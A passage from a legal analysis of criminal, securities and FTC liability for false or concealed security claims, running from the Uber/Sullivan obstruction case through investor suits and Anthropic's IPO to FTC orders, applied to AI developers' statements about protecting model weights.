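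Sullivan asked Judge Orrick to instruct the jury that it had to find a nexus, or link, between his conduct and the proceeding he was accused of obstructing. Orrick refused because the Ninth Circuit had decided in 2006 that juries in section 1505 cases need no such instruction. While the appeal was pending, the government changed its position and conceded that the statute requires a nexus, but argued that the jury instructions had conveyed this anyway. The Ninth Circuit agreed because there was only one proceeding, Sullivan knew about it, and the jury had to find that he intentionally tried to obstruct it, which in the court's view implied a link.

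In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Sullivan's lawyers Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello countered that reasoning with a good point, that a person can intend a result that is unlikely to happen. Aguilar intended to obstruct the grand jury, and the Supreme Court still found no nexus. They asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter because federal appeals courts disagree. By their account, the Second and Seventh Circuits require a nexus under section 1505, while the Ninth and Sixth do not.

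The missing instruction probably made little difference to this verdict, because Sullivan approved a false statement to the agency investigating Uber, an act very closely linked to the proceeding. If the case had rested only on the payment to the hackers, jurors would have had more reason to disagree about that link.

The government's lawyers repeated the concession in May 2026. Sauer, Duva and Laing, in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026), added that trial courts might well give fuller instructions on the point in future, but argued that the evidence against Sullivan was overwhelming. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 29 June, without giving reasons (*Order List*, 2026). The refusal leaves the conviction standing but does not endorse the lower court's reasoning.

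#### Whether silence is enough

Sullivan also asked the trial judge to instruct the jury that it could convict him for withholding information only if prosecutors proved that he personally had a duty to tell the FTC. The judge refused, because Congress had included withholding information in the definition of "corruptly" without mentioning any duty.

The Ninth Circuit relied on another provision, 18 U.S.C. 2(b), without deciding who was right. Under that provision, a person who wilfully causes someone else to do a criminal act is guilty as though he had done it himself. Everyone accepted that Uber had a duty to disclose the breach to the FTC, so if Sullivan caused Uber to stay silent, he was liable whether or not he had a duty of his own. The court concluded that, on this evidence, no jury could have found that he withheld the information to influence the FTC without also finding that he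 caused Uber to withhold it, so any mistake in the instructions was harmless.

A security chief therefore cannot escape liability by arguing that only the company had a duty to disclose. But nobody disputed that Uber had that duty, so the court did not have to explain where it came from. If an agency had never asked a developer about its security, and the developer had told the agency nothing about it, the developer could still argue that it had no duty to volunteer bad news.

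#### Why the agreement could not erase the hack

Sullivan argued that the agreement gave the hackers Uber's permission retroactively, which would mean they had committed no felony for him to conceal. The federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization", and the court held that permission must exist at the moment of access.

The court also considered the consequences of Sullivan's reading. A company could retroactively withdraw its permission from an honest researcher who had tested its systems the day before. Thieves could copy data and demand an amnesty along with a ransom. The court left open whether a bug bounty programme can authorise researchers in advance.

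Sullivan's fallback argument was that he honestly believed the agreement had made the hack legal. Clark gave this some support, testifying that he had told the team it could treat the incident as an authorised bug bounty if it secured the data and got an agreement signed. The court was not persuaded. It reasoned that an agreement meant to legalise the hack would have described it accurately, and that a year later Sullivan was still calling the intruder "unauthorized" in an email to Khosrowshahi. A jury could also infer that he knew hacking was a felony, because as a prosecutor he had signed a plea agreement in a hacking case that listed a five-year maximum sentence.

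The same rule would apply to stolen model weights. If a developer pays the thief to delete his copy, the theft is still a felony, and an agreement that describes the theft as research may become evidence that someone tried to conceal it.

### The sentence and the warning

On 4 May 2023 Judge Orrick sentenced Sullivan to three years of probation (some accounts wrongly say three months), a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. Prosecutors had asked for 15 months in prison. The judge said if he had a similar case the next day, the defendant would go to prison "even if the defendant had the character of Pope Francis". Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023) quotes him telling Sullivan that he "got a break" because the case was "such an unusual one-off".

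In November 2024 the judge refused to end Sullivan's probation early, citing the need to deter others and the "already lenient" sentence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Convicted Uber Security Chief Denied Early Probation Release* (2024). He praised Sullivan's conduct on probation in the same order.

The warning does not bind other judges, but no later security chief can benefit, as Sullivan did, from being the first defendant of his kind. According to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict* (2023), the prosecutor could not name a comparable case that had called for prison, but future prosecutors will be able to cite Sullivan's case as a comparison.

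### Was he doing his job?

Swaminathan and colleagues wrote that Sullivan had been convicted of "the crime of doing his job". They pointed out that 31 other employees knew about the incident as it unfolded, that Kalanick approved the payment, and that the team documented its work in detail. They said the legal department decided which incidents Uber disclosed. Uber had not told the FTC about more than 100 earlier bug bounties, and the agency's former lead lawyer testified that the bounty programme "wasn't particularly relevant" to the investigation.

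Some of these points are weaker than they seem. The FTC had little reason to care about routine bug reports, but it was investigating how a hacker had used a key left in Uber's code to copy personal data, and the same thing had just happened again. The detailed internal log did not help the FTC, which never saw it.

The point about the lawyers is more serious. The defence says that the in-house lawyer who managed the FTC matter knew about the breach, while the Justice Department says that Sullivan hid it from every lawyer handling or overseeing the investigation. The Ninth Circuit found only that he had not told the general counsel. If the defence is right, more people were responsible for the silence than the prosecution suggested, although that would not make Sullivan innocent. Sauer and colleagues reply that hiding the breach was evidently not his job because Uber fired him for it, but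 this is not very convincing, since the chief executive who fired him was not the one who had approved the payment.

At Sullivan's sentencing, Judge Orrick asked why Kalanick had not been charged and called him "at least as culpable" as Sullivan. The prosecutor declined to discuss it.

Swaminathan and colleagues also objected more broadly that, without a clear nexus requirement, ordinary decisions that happen to keep information from an agency could become felonies. Agency investigations can last for years and change scope, and employees have to keep dealing with incidents in the meantime. The government's concession partly answers this objection, but until the Ninth Circuit changes its rule, a trial judge in California may still refuse to give the instruction.

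#### The security profession

The judge received 186 letters, at least one signed by more than 50 security chiefs. Many in the profession thought Uber had made Sullivan a scapegoat, and some wrote that they would be afraid to do their jobs if he went to prison. They feared that a security chief who makes a hard decision in an emergency, with incomplete facts, might later have to defend it in criminal court.

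Judge Orrick said he was not sure that the letter writers understood the facts. The prosecutor said the case was about obstruction of justice and had little to do with bug bounties or security techniques. The evidence mostly supports the judge and the prosecutor. A security chief may have to decide within hours whether to pay a hacker, but Sullivan had months to correct what Uber had told the FTC, and he approved more false statements instead.

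Sullivan conceded some of this at the hearing, saying, "I should have fought for transparency." He told the judge that he had been advising other security chiefs to demand openness from their companies and to resign if they didn't get it. His lawyer said that companies were already becoming more willing to disclose breaches, even when it was unclear whether the law required it. That would be a good result, but the lawyer was asking for leniency and had a reason to say so.

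### When a developer misleads a reviewer

Suppose an AI developer signs a pre-training attestation for a private reviewer, stating that only 20 people can read its model weights, when the signer knows the number is 200. If no federal inquiry is open, the false statement is not obstruction. It is not misprision either, because nobody else has committed a felony for the signer to conceal.

A signer who lies to cover up a theft could be charged with misprision even without an inquiry. Suppose hackers copied an earlier model's weights in March, and in June the signer, who knows about the theft and has not reported it, attests that there has been no unauthorised access. Sullivan's case does not settle whether lying to a private reviewer counts as concealing the crime from the authorities. But the judge asked the jury to find only an affirmative act to conceal the crime, and a signed denial looks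 like one.

An inquiry that opens later does not turn the original attestation into obstruction, because no proceeding was pending when the developer signed it. But if the developer sends the attestation to the agency during the inquiry as evidence of good security, or learns that the agency is relying on it and deliberately leaves the error in place, its executives are in much the same position as Sullivan. When an investigation begins, a careful company would therefore reread what it has told reviewers and correct anything relevant that was false or has become false.

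The hardest case is a lie to a private reviewer while an agency's inquiry is open. If the developer knows that the agency will receive the reviewer's report and rely on it, the link between the lie and the inquiry is fairly direct. If the agency might or might not ask for the report, the lie resembles Aguilar's lie to the FBI agent. The subject of the inquiry also matters, since a false statement about weight security is unlikely to obstruct an investigation into, say, subscriber billing. These distinctions have some practical importance now that the FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, as one of its officials confirmed to Reuters in September 2026.

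Even a government laboratory that examines a developer's defences at the developer's invitation may not be conducting a "proceeding", as section 1505 requires. The general ban on lying to the federal government would probably be the easier charge.

Section 1505 also covers any inquiry or investigation by the House, the Senate, a committee of either, or a joint committee, with the same penalties and the same definition of "corruptly". A developer that misleads a Senate committee about its security, or hides a relevant document from it, could therefore face this charge even if no agency is investigating. Senators have begun asking AI developers about their security, but a letter from one senator is not necessarily a committee inquiry, so a developer's lawyers would want to know on whose authority the senator is asking before they reply.

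## Shareholder lawsuits over security statements

Investors who lose money on a company's shares can also sue over what it said about its security, and they often sue before regulators do. A pension fund for New York carpenters sued SolarWinds in February 2021, less than two months after the company disclosed the attack and well over two years before the SEC sued. Such suits usually rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities, which both the agency and private investors can enforce.

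### What investors have to prove

In the Ninth Circuit's *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), the court worked from six elements that a private plaintiff must establish:

1. The defendant misstated a material fact, or left one out in a way that made its other words misleading.
2. It acted with scienter.
3. The misstatement was connected with the purchase or sale of a security.
4. The investor relied on it.
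5. The investor lost money.
6. The misstatement caused the loss.

Shareholders who sue must prove that they relied on the false statement, that they lost money, and that the statement caused the loss. The SEC does not have to prove any of these. Reliance is usually easier to prove for investors in a listed company, because since 1988 the Supreme Court has let courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements. Someone who bought at that price relied on the statement indirectly, even without reading it.

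Causation is harder to prove. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that paying an inflated price is not enough, since a buyer who sells before the truth comes out may pass the inflated price on to the next buyer. Investors normally have to show that the price fell because the truth emerged, not because of other bad news.

A 1995 statute also requires that a private plaintiff's complaint identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and allege facts that give rise to a strong inference of scienter. The Supreme Court has held that an inference is strong only if it is at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. The same statute generally bars plaintiffs from demanding documents until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss. The SEC had SolarWinds's internal slides before it wrote its complaint, but a pension fund suing as a shareholder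 has to rely on press reports and former employees.

The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone, or a "pure omission", does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. Investors therefore need to identify a statement that the omitted fact made misleading, and in security cases they often find one in the company's risk disclosures.

### Alphabet's warning

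In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users to outside developers for three years. Facebook was then in the middle of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. According to the investors' complaint, Google's legal staff warned in a memo that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators' attention, and its chief executive approved keeping it secret.

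Google's parent, Alphabet, had told investors in its annual report that a breach exposing user data could damage its reputation and business. In its next two quarterly reports, it said its risk factors had not materially changed. When a newspaper revealed the flaw in October 2018, Alphabet's shares fell.

The trial judge dismissed the suit, but the Ninth Circuit revived the claims over those two quarterly reports. It held that investors could sue over the statements that nothing material had changed, together with the warning those statements referred to. The panel reasoned, as quoted on Jim Hamilton's blog (2022), that a company can mislead investors by speaking only of "as-yet-unrealized risks" when some have already come about. Although Google had fixed the flaw before the reports were filed, the court thought a three-year exposure still mattered to a business that depends on users' trust.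 The court also found a strong inference that Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, knew about the flaw, and it attributed his knowledge to the company.

The claims over Alphabet's general statements of commitment to privacy failed as puffery. Alphabet asked the Supreme Court to reverse the rest of the ruling, arguing that a "risk" is by definition something that has not happened yet. By Alphabet's count, the Fourth and Sixth Circuits agreed, while the First, Third, Ninth and D.C. Circuits were among those that did not. The Court declined to hear the case in 2022. Two years later it took up a similar case against Facebook, then dismissed it without deciding the question. Alphabet settled with its investors in 2024 for $350 million.

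The decision partly fills the gap that state breach-notification laws leave for model weights. If hackers copied the weights of a developer's older model, and the developer then sold shares using a document that warned that hackers "could" steal its weights, the warning would probably be misleading, even if the developer had since fixed the vulnerability.

### Marriott's assurances

Marriott bought the hotel company Starwood in 2016, including a reservation system that hackers had already entered. Marriott discovered the intrusion in September 2018 and disclosed it that November. Investors alleged that 73 public statements were misleading because Marriott had left out how vulnerable the Starwood system was, according to Akin Gump's *Fourth Circuit Rules Omission of Marriott's Data Vulnerabilities Not Actionable*. After the trial judge dismissed the suit, the investors appealed over 18 of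 the statements. The Fourth Circuit (2022) found none of the 18 actionable.

In the best-known of these statements, Marriott called the integrity and protection of customer data "critical to us". The investors said this gave the impression that Marriott was protecting the data it had acquired. The court disagreed, because the statement described how much the data mattered to the business. Nothing in the complaint contradicted that, since a company can have weak defences and still regard its data as critical.

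A privacy notice on Starwood's website came closer to a checkable claim. It said that "all Starwood owned web sites and servers have security measures in place" to help protect personal data, as quoted in Patterson Belknap's *Analysis of the Fourth Circuit's Opinion in In re Marriott International, Inc*. The claim covered every site and server, but "security measures" could mean almost anything, and even a badly protected server has some. An AI developer could truthfully say the same of model weights protected only by a password.

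The court also rejected the claims over Marriott's cyber-risk warnings. This result looks inconsistent with *Alphabet*, and the two courts may well read risk factors differently, but the facts also differed. Google's executives allegedly knew about the exposure when Alphabet filed its reports, whereas Marriott did not know about the break-in for most of the period covered by the suit.

### Two rulings from one judge in Texas

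In March 2022, Judge Robert Pitman of the federal trial court in Austin let most of the investors' suit against SolarWinds go forward. In January 2026, he dismissed all of a similar suit against CrowdStrike.

The SolarWinds investors sued over the same website Security Statement that the SEC later used, including its claims about passwords. Judge Pitman of the Western District of Texas found in *In re SolarWinds Corporation Securities Litigation* that they had adequately alleged that the statement was false, that Timothy Brown had the necessary state of mind, and that the false statement had caused their losses. He gave little weight to the usual defence in these cases, that a company hit by a clever attack is a victim and not a fraud. Most such suits were failing at the time, according to The D&O Diary's *Dismissal Motion Largely Denied in the SolarWinds Cybersecurity-Related Securities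 Suit* (2022).

Judge Pitman's treatment of the two executives helps predict who else might be liable. He kept Brown in the case. Brown was "the face (literally)" of security at SolarWinds, the judge wrote, and regularly gave interviews and wrote articles endorsing the company's practices, as Paulsen reported for Courthouse News. Pitman dismissed the claims against Kevin Thompson, the former chief executive, who had never presented himself as an authority on security. The investors had alleged only in broad terms that Thompson cared more about cutting costs. Judge Engelmayer later dismissed the SEC's claims over publicity like Brown's as puffery, but Pitman thought it helped to show that Brown ought to have known whether the specific statements about security were true.

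The investors claimed losses of more than $620 million, according to *New York City District Council of Carpenters Pension Fund v. SolarWinds Corporation*, a case page by their lawyers, BLB&G. The two sides began exchanging evidence in May 2022, and by the end of that year SolarWinds had agreed to settle for $26 million, about 4% of the alleged loss.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security software company CrowdStrike crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Shareholders led by New York State's comptroller sued, alleging that the company had concealed poor testing and quality control. In *In re CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Securities Litigation*, Judge Pitman of the Western District of Texas found that only two of the 15 challenged statements were adequately alleged to be false or misleading. According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Securities Litigation Quarterly* (2026), the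 challenges to the other 13 failed because the shareholders had taken some statements out of context, others would not have misled a reasonable investor, and in some cases CrowdStrike's own risk disclosures had covered the danger.

Pitman dismissed the suit despite the two surviving statements because he found no strong inference of scienter. The shareholders had argued that CrowdStrike's leaders created a culture that put speed ahead of care. Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026) reports that he did not accept this as a substitute for evidence that the leaders had a motive to mislead or were severely reckless. He allowed the shareholders to amend their complaint, but they chose not to.

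Pitman's ruling suggests that the same argument would not much help investors suing an AI developer, even though accusations that the industry is racing are easy to find. They would need something like an audit showing that the access list was wrong, and evidence that the person who vouched for the list had seen the audit.

### Developers that sell shares privately

Private share sales fall under Rule 10b-5 too. The blood-testing company Theranos never listed its shares, but in 2018 the SEC charged it and its founder with fraud for raising more than $700 million with false claims about its technology.

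Unlike a shareholder in Alphabet, a private investor in an AI developer would have to show that he received the false statement himself and relied on it, because without an efficient market there is no presumption of reliance. The statement could be a claim in a fundraising presentation or an answer to his written questions about the security of model weights. Without a daily share price, he would also have to prove his loss in some other way, perhaps from the price of a later funding round.

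Large investors can avoid much of the difficulty of proving fraud by negotiating warranties. If the developer warrants in the purchase agreement that nobody has stolen its model weights, and someone has, the investor can generally claim for breach of warranty without proving that anyone lied. Smaller buyers, such as people who buy employees' shares second-hand, rarely get such terms.

### Anthropic's public offering

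Some frontier developers, such as Google, belong to companies that have been listed for years. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC in June and filed publicly in late October. The shares sold for $83 each, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports proceeds of $81.3 billion, a record.

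A public offering adds liability under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. If a registration statement contained a material misstatement when it took effect, or omitted a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading, people who bought the registered shares can sue the issuer. They do not have to prove scienter or even carelessness, or ordinarily reliance. The directors, the underwriters and the executives who signed can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but this defense is not available to the issuer.

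#### What the filing said about weights

Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month to better protect its model weights and other intellectual property from theft, according to a Reuters report relayed in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Anthropic added that such delays could hold back revenue and let competitors get ahead. It also warned that hackers, including those working for governments, could access its proprietary data, and that spies might take jobs at the company under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

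The statement about the delay describes a past fact, so it would be false if, for example, the real reason had been a shortage of chips. It is probably also material, since the company told investors that delays cost money. The warning about hackers is general, and it could be misleading under *Alphabet* only if a theft had already happened. Under Rule 10b-5, investors would have to show that executives knew about the theft or were reckless. Under Section 11, they could argue that the warning misled them even if nobody at the company had noticed the theft. Courts might resist that argument because it would make a company liable for not disclosing a theft it could not detect.

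The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. A company is therefore safer writing "We believe our weights are well protected" than "only 20 people can read our weights", unless it never checked how well they were protected or its own security team had said they were not.

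#### Who could recover, and how much

Section 11 damages depend on the offering price, even for someone who paid more. Anthropic's offering price was $83, and its first trade was at $111.50. Suppose someone who bought at $111.50 sells after a false security claim comes to light. If she sells at $90, she loses $21.50 a share but can recover nothing under Section 11, because she sold above the offering price. If she sells at $60, she can recover at most $23 a share, and less if Anthropic shows that other news caused part of the fall. To recover the rest of her loss in either case, she would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and prove scienter.

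She would also have to show that her shares came from the offering. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), a suit over a listing in which registered and unregistered shares traded side by side. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic let most employees sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. If those shares were not registered in the same filing as the offering, someone who bought on the exchange may struggle to prove that hers came from it. Investors who bought directly in the offering at $83 would not have this problem.

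Plaintiffs often bring Section 11 and Rule 10b-5 claims together, and both can fail. For example, the Second Circuit recently upheld the dismissal of such a suit over the sales practices of Mobileye, a driving-technology company (Goodwin, 2026).

### What the chief executive says after the listing

Section 11 covers only the registration statement. Anything Anthropic's executives publish later falls under Rule 10b-5, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about weight security within two weeks of the listing. He wrote in a 30 November essay that Anthropic was delaying the pre-training of its next model from November to January, partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next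 AI model to January*, he also wrote that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

These statements carry different levels of risk for the person making them. The claim that no incident caused the delay is the easiest to disprove, because a single internal email could do it, and investors would care if it were false. The number of fixed issues can also be checked, though an investor would have to show that a wrong number mattered. "Highly restricted" is vaguer, and a court might call it puffery unless, for example, half the staff had access to the clusters. Amodei's position is also closer to Brown's than to Thompson's, because he wrote about security in such detail under his own name.

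Promises get more protection. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He later said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. The 1995 statute that made private suits harder also shelters many forward-looking statements like these by listed companies. Investors generally lose if the company attached meaningful warnings to the statement, or if they cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. The statute does not shelter statements made in an initial public offering.

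In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi took the registration statement to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. If so, an investor who later complained that the company had broken its promise to pace itself would have to explain why he ignored the filing. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model suggests that it has been more willing to act alone than Zvi expected.

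### Lies that cost shareholders nothing

The Supreme Court held in *Blue Chip Stamps* (1975) that only people who bought or sold a company's securities can sue for damages under Rule 10b-5. If thieves used a developer's stolen model weights to attack a hospital, the hospital could not sue under securities law, even if the developer's statements about its security were false.

Shareholders may have no loss to recover even when a developer lies about its security. A developer might tell the public that it has finished an expensive upgrade to the security of its model weights, when it skipped the work and started training two months early. The model comes out ahead of its rivals and the share price rises. When the truth emerges, investors may decide that the lie was good for business, and if the price does not fall, they have no loss to claim. Investor suits are therefore weakest in cases like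 this, where the lie makes shareholders richer and the added risk of theft falls mostly on people outside the company.

Anthropic's legal form gives shareholders another, narrow ground for suing. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against other people's interests and a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed company of this kind can sue to enforce that duty if together they hold the lesser of 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. They do not have to show that the share price fell. But the directors win if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that every sensible person would reject. The suit is also about how they ran the company, so a false statement would serve only as evidence.

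Confidentiality also limits shareholder lawsuits. If a developer gives a false pre-training attestation to a reviewer who keeps it private, investors never learn of it, so it cannot have affected the share price. But the developer might then tell investors that an independent reviewer examined its security and raised no objection. That statement is literally true but misleads anyone who does not know that the developer lied to the reviewer, and investors could sue over it even if the attestation was never made public.

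## The Federal Trade Commission's cases on deceptive security claims

The FTC can act over a false security claim even if no investor lost money on it. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and since the early 2000s the agency has enforced it against companies that protected data badly or misdescribed how they protected it. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a customer who feels cheated can complain to the agency but cannot sue under that section.

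### What counts as deception

The FTC still follows the test for deception that it set out in a letter to Congress (FTC, 1983). A company deceives if it makes a representation, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the point is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The speaker's state of mind is not part of the test, and the agency does not have to show that the claim fooled anyone. The honest but misinformed signer in the earlier hardware-key example almost certainly committed no fraud, but if her sentence appeared on a sign-up page, her company may still have deceived its customers.

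The FTC judges the overall impression that a claim makes. If reasonable people could understand a sentence in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one, and accurate fine print may not correct a misleading headline. A claim is not deceptive merely because a few customers misunderstand it, so a baker can sell Danish pastry made in America even if a few customers think it came from Denmark. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. It therefore assumes more expertise in readers of a security document written for corporate engineers than in readers of a banner on a consumer app.

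A footnote in the letter adds that someone who makes an objective claim implies that he has grounds for it, so a claim without a reasonable basis is deceptive. If a developer wrote "nobody can copy our weights off the network" without ever testing this, it could be liable on that ground alone, even if the claim was true.

Like the courts in investor suits, the FTC generally does not act against puffery, but it examines the surrounding text closely. It once rejected a puffery defence from a company that had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the rest of the advertisement encouraged buyers to take the phrase seriously. Materiality is easier to establish than in a securities case, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material and the company has to produce evidence that consumers did not care about them.

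### Weak security without a false claim

Section 5 also forbids unfair practices, which a company can commit without saying anything about its security. Congress defined a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC readily applies this definition to poorly protected customer data, because customers cannot inspect a company's servers.

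The hotel group Wyndham contested that reading. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stolen payment card details and other data belonging to more than 619,000 people. Wyndham argued that if weak cybersecurity was unfair, the FTC could also regulate the locks on hotel room doors and sue supermarkets that were slow to sweep up banana peels. The Third Circuit rejected this argument in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), replying that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if 619,000 customers had slipped on its peels.

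Nine years later the SolarWinds judge accepted a very similar argument about padlocks and storage sheds. The two rulings are consistent because the word "accounting" narrowed the SEC's law, whereas Congress deliberately left "unfair" broad in the FTC's.

Wyndham also complained that the FTC had never told companies what level of security it expected. The court held that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute. Wyndham had already suffered two break-ins, so it could not easily claim surprise when a third security lapse exposed it to a lawsuit.

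### Drizly and its chief executive

Drizly, which Uber bought in 2021, ran an online marketplace for alcohol. For several years, it stated in its privacy policy that "All information we collect is securely stored within our database" and that it used standard practices such as encryption and firewalls.

According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Drizly, LLC*, the company gave an executive access to its GitHub source code in April 2018 for a one-day programming event and never withdrew that access. He protected the account with a seven-character password he had used elsewhere. In July 2020 an intruder got into the account with login details from an unrelated breach, found keys to Drizly's cloud storage in the code, and copied the records of about 2.5 million customers. Drizly learned from media reports that criminals were selling its customers' accounts. The FTC pointed out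 that in 2018 it had publicly described how hackers reached Uber's data by much the same route.

The FTC charged Drizly's weak practices as unfair and its privacy policy as deceptive. It read the policy as a claim that Drizly used appropriate safeguards, then listed the safeguards that were missing, though it did not allege that Drizly had no encryption or firewalls. Investors have not persuaded a court to read a company's security claims so aggressively. The Fourth Circuit found nothing false in Starwood's statement that its servers had "security measures in place", and Drizly's second, shorter policy was hardly more specific. Drizly had also warned that no security system is perfect. It settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no judge decided whether the FTC had read too much into a routine paragraph.

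The FTC issued the final order in January 2023 and imposed no fine. The order bars Drizly from misrepresenting how it protects personal information and requires it to delete data it does not need. Employees must log in by a method that resists phishing, and the company must scan for vulnerabilities every four months. An outside assessor must examine the security programme every two years for 20 years.

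#### The order that follows the executive

The FTC also named James Cory Rellas, Drizly's co-founder and chief executive. Until January 2033, he has duties at any business that holds personal information on at least 25,000 consumers if he is its majority owner, its chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security. He must make sure the business has a proper security programme within 180 days. These duties did not end when Uber closed Drizly in 2024.

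The FTC can bind an executive in this way by showing only that he participated directly in the deceptive practice or had authority to control it, according to Commissioner Christine Wilson, quoted in *FTC proposes order against Drizly and its CEO for security failures*. To make him pay money, the agency would also have to show that he knew of the deception or was recklessly indifferent to it. The complaint faulted Rellas mainly for his choices as a manager. He had hired senior executives for finance, marketing, human resources and several other functions, but none for security.

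Wilson voted for the case against the company but dissented from naming Rellas, according to The Record's *FTC seeks action against Drizly and its CEO for cybersecurity failures*. She objected that the agency was substituting its own judgement about a chief executive's priorities for the company's. Lina Khan, the agency's chair at the time, disagreed, arguing in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan and Bedoya, 2022) that running a large company does not excuse a chief executive from legal duties. Wilson's objection is stronger when the failure is a forgotten account four levels below the chief executive, and much weaker when he personally approved the false claim, as the head of an AI company might when it announces a security upgrade.

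### GoDaddy

GoDaddy hosts websites, many of them for small businesses. In 2020 its hosting page advertised "Award-winning security", according to the FTC's *GoDaddy Complaint*. The agency alleged that the company failed to keep track of software that needed updating, to monitor its hosting systems adequately, or to separate them from less secure ones. According to the FTC's summary of the allegations, intruders repeatedly got into customers' websites between 2019 and December 2022. The FTC charged GoDaddy with unfairness and deception and, in a separate count, with falsely claiming to follow Privacy Shield, a framework for moving personal data from Europe to the United States.

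On its own, "award-winning security" resembles the boasts that the SolarWinds judge dismissed as puffery. The FTC reads such a phrase together with everything else on the page, but because GoDaddy also settled, the agency never had to defend that reading. Both Democrats and Republicans supported the settlement. All five commissioners accepted it in January 2025, and in May, after a change of administration, the three then in office voted to finalise it. The FTC noted one partial dissent, over the Privacy Shield count.

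The FTC's order in *In the Matter of GoDaddy Inc* forbids GoDaddy from misrepresenting how well it protects any hosting service, whether or not the service holds personal data. A similar order against an AI developer could cover the servers that store its model weights.

#### Lies to the assessor

The GoDaddy and Drizly orders come closer than anything else in this body of law to requiring a security attestation backed by a penalty. Each year a senior executive must certify to the FTC that the company has met the order's requirements and has corrected or disclosed every material failure it knows of. The executive may rely on colleagues who know the systems better, but under Drizly's order that reliance must be reasonable.

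The agency does not allow the outside assessor to base any finding primarily on what managers assert or attest. The assessor must identify the evidence examined, explain why it was sufficient, and report how many hours each team member worked. The company must disclose all material facts to the assessor and must not misrepresent any of them.

That last duty matters for AI developers because the other laws usually don't cover a lie to a private auditor. Once a company is under an order like GoDaddy's, such a lie violates the order even if the auditor lost nothing, no consumer heard it and nobody bought shares because of it.

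### Stolen cryptocurrency

In December 2025 the FTC announced a settlement in a third case, against Illusory Systems, which ran Nomad, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. The company had promoted the service as "security-first". According to the agency, Illusory released inadequately tested code in June 2022, and within weeks thieves exploited a flaw in it to steal about $186 million from customers. The FTC alleged that the company had also neglected well-known safeguards that would have limited the losses.

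The settlement bars Illusory from misrepresenting its security and requires a security programme and regular outside assessments. Illusory must also return to customers any stolen money it recovers and has not already repaid. Illusory's "security-first" slogan is about as vague as Marriott's statement that protecting customer data was "critical", over which investors unsuccessfully sued for fraud. The FTC had an easier task because it could also charge the careless release of code as an unfair practice, and that charge would stand even if a court found the slogan meaningless.

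### Why the first violation is cheap

All three companies settled, as companies usually do. LabMD, a medical testing company, refused to settle its case. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable security programme. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order because it did not tell the company to do or stop doing anything specific. If the FTC had later accused LabMD of disobeying the order, the judge would have had only each side's expert to rely on in deciding what was reasonable. The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's weak security had been unfair, so the ruling limited how the FTC writes orders more than which companies it can pursue.

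The FTC has since written more detailed orders, such as Drizly's, which requires scans every four months. Because it is more specific, a developer's promise to scan every four months would also be easier for a reviewer to enforce than a promise of "reasonable security for model weights".

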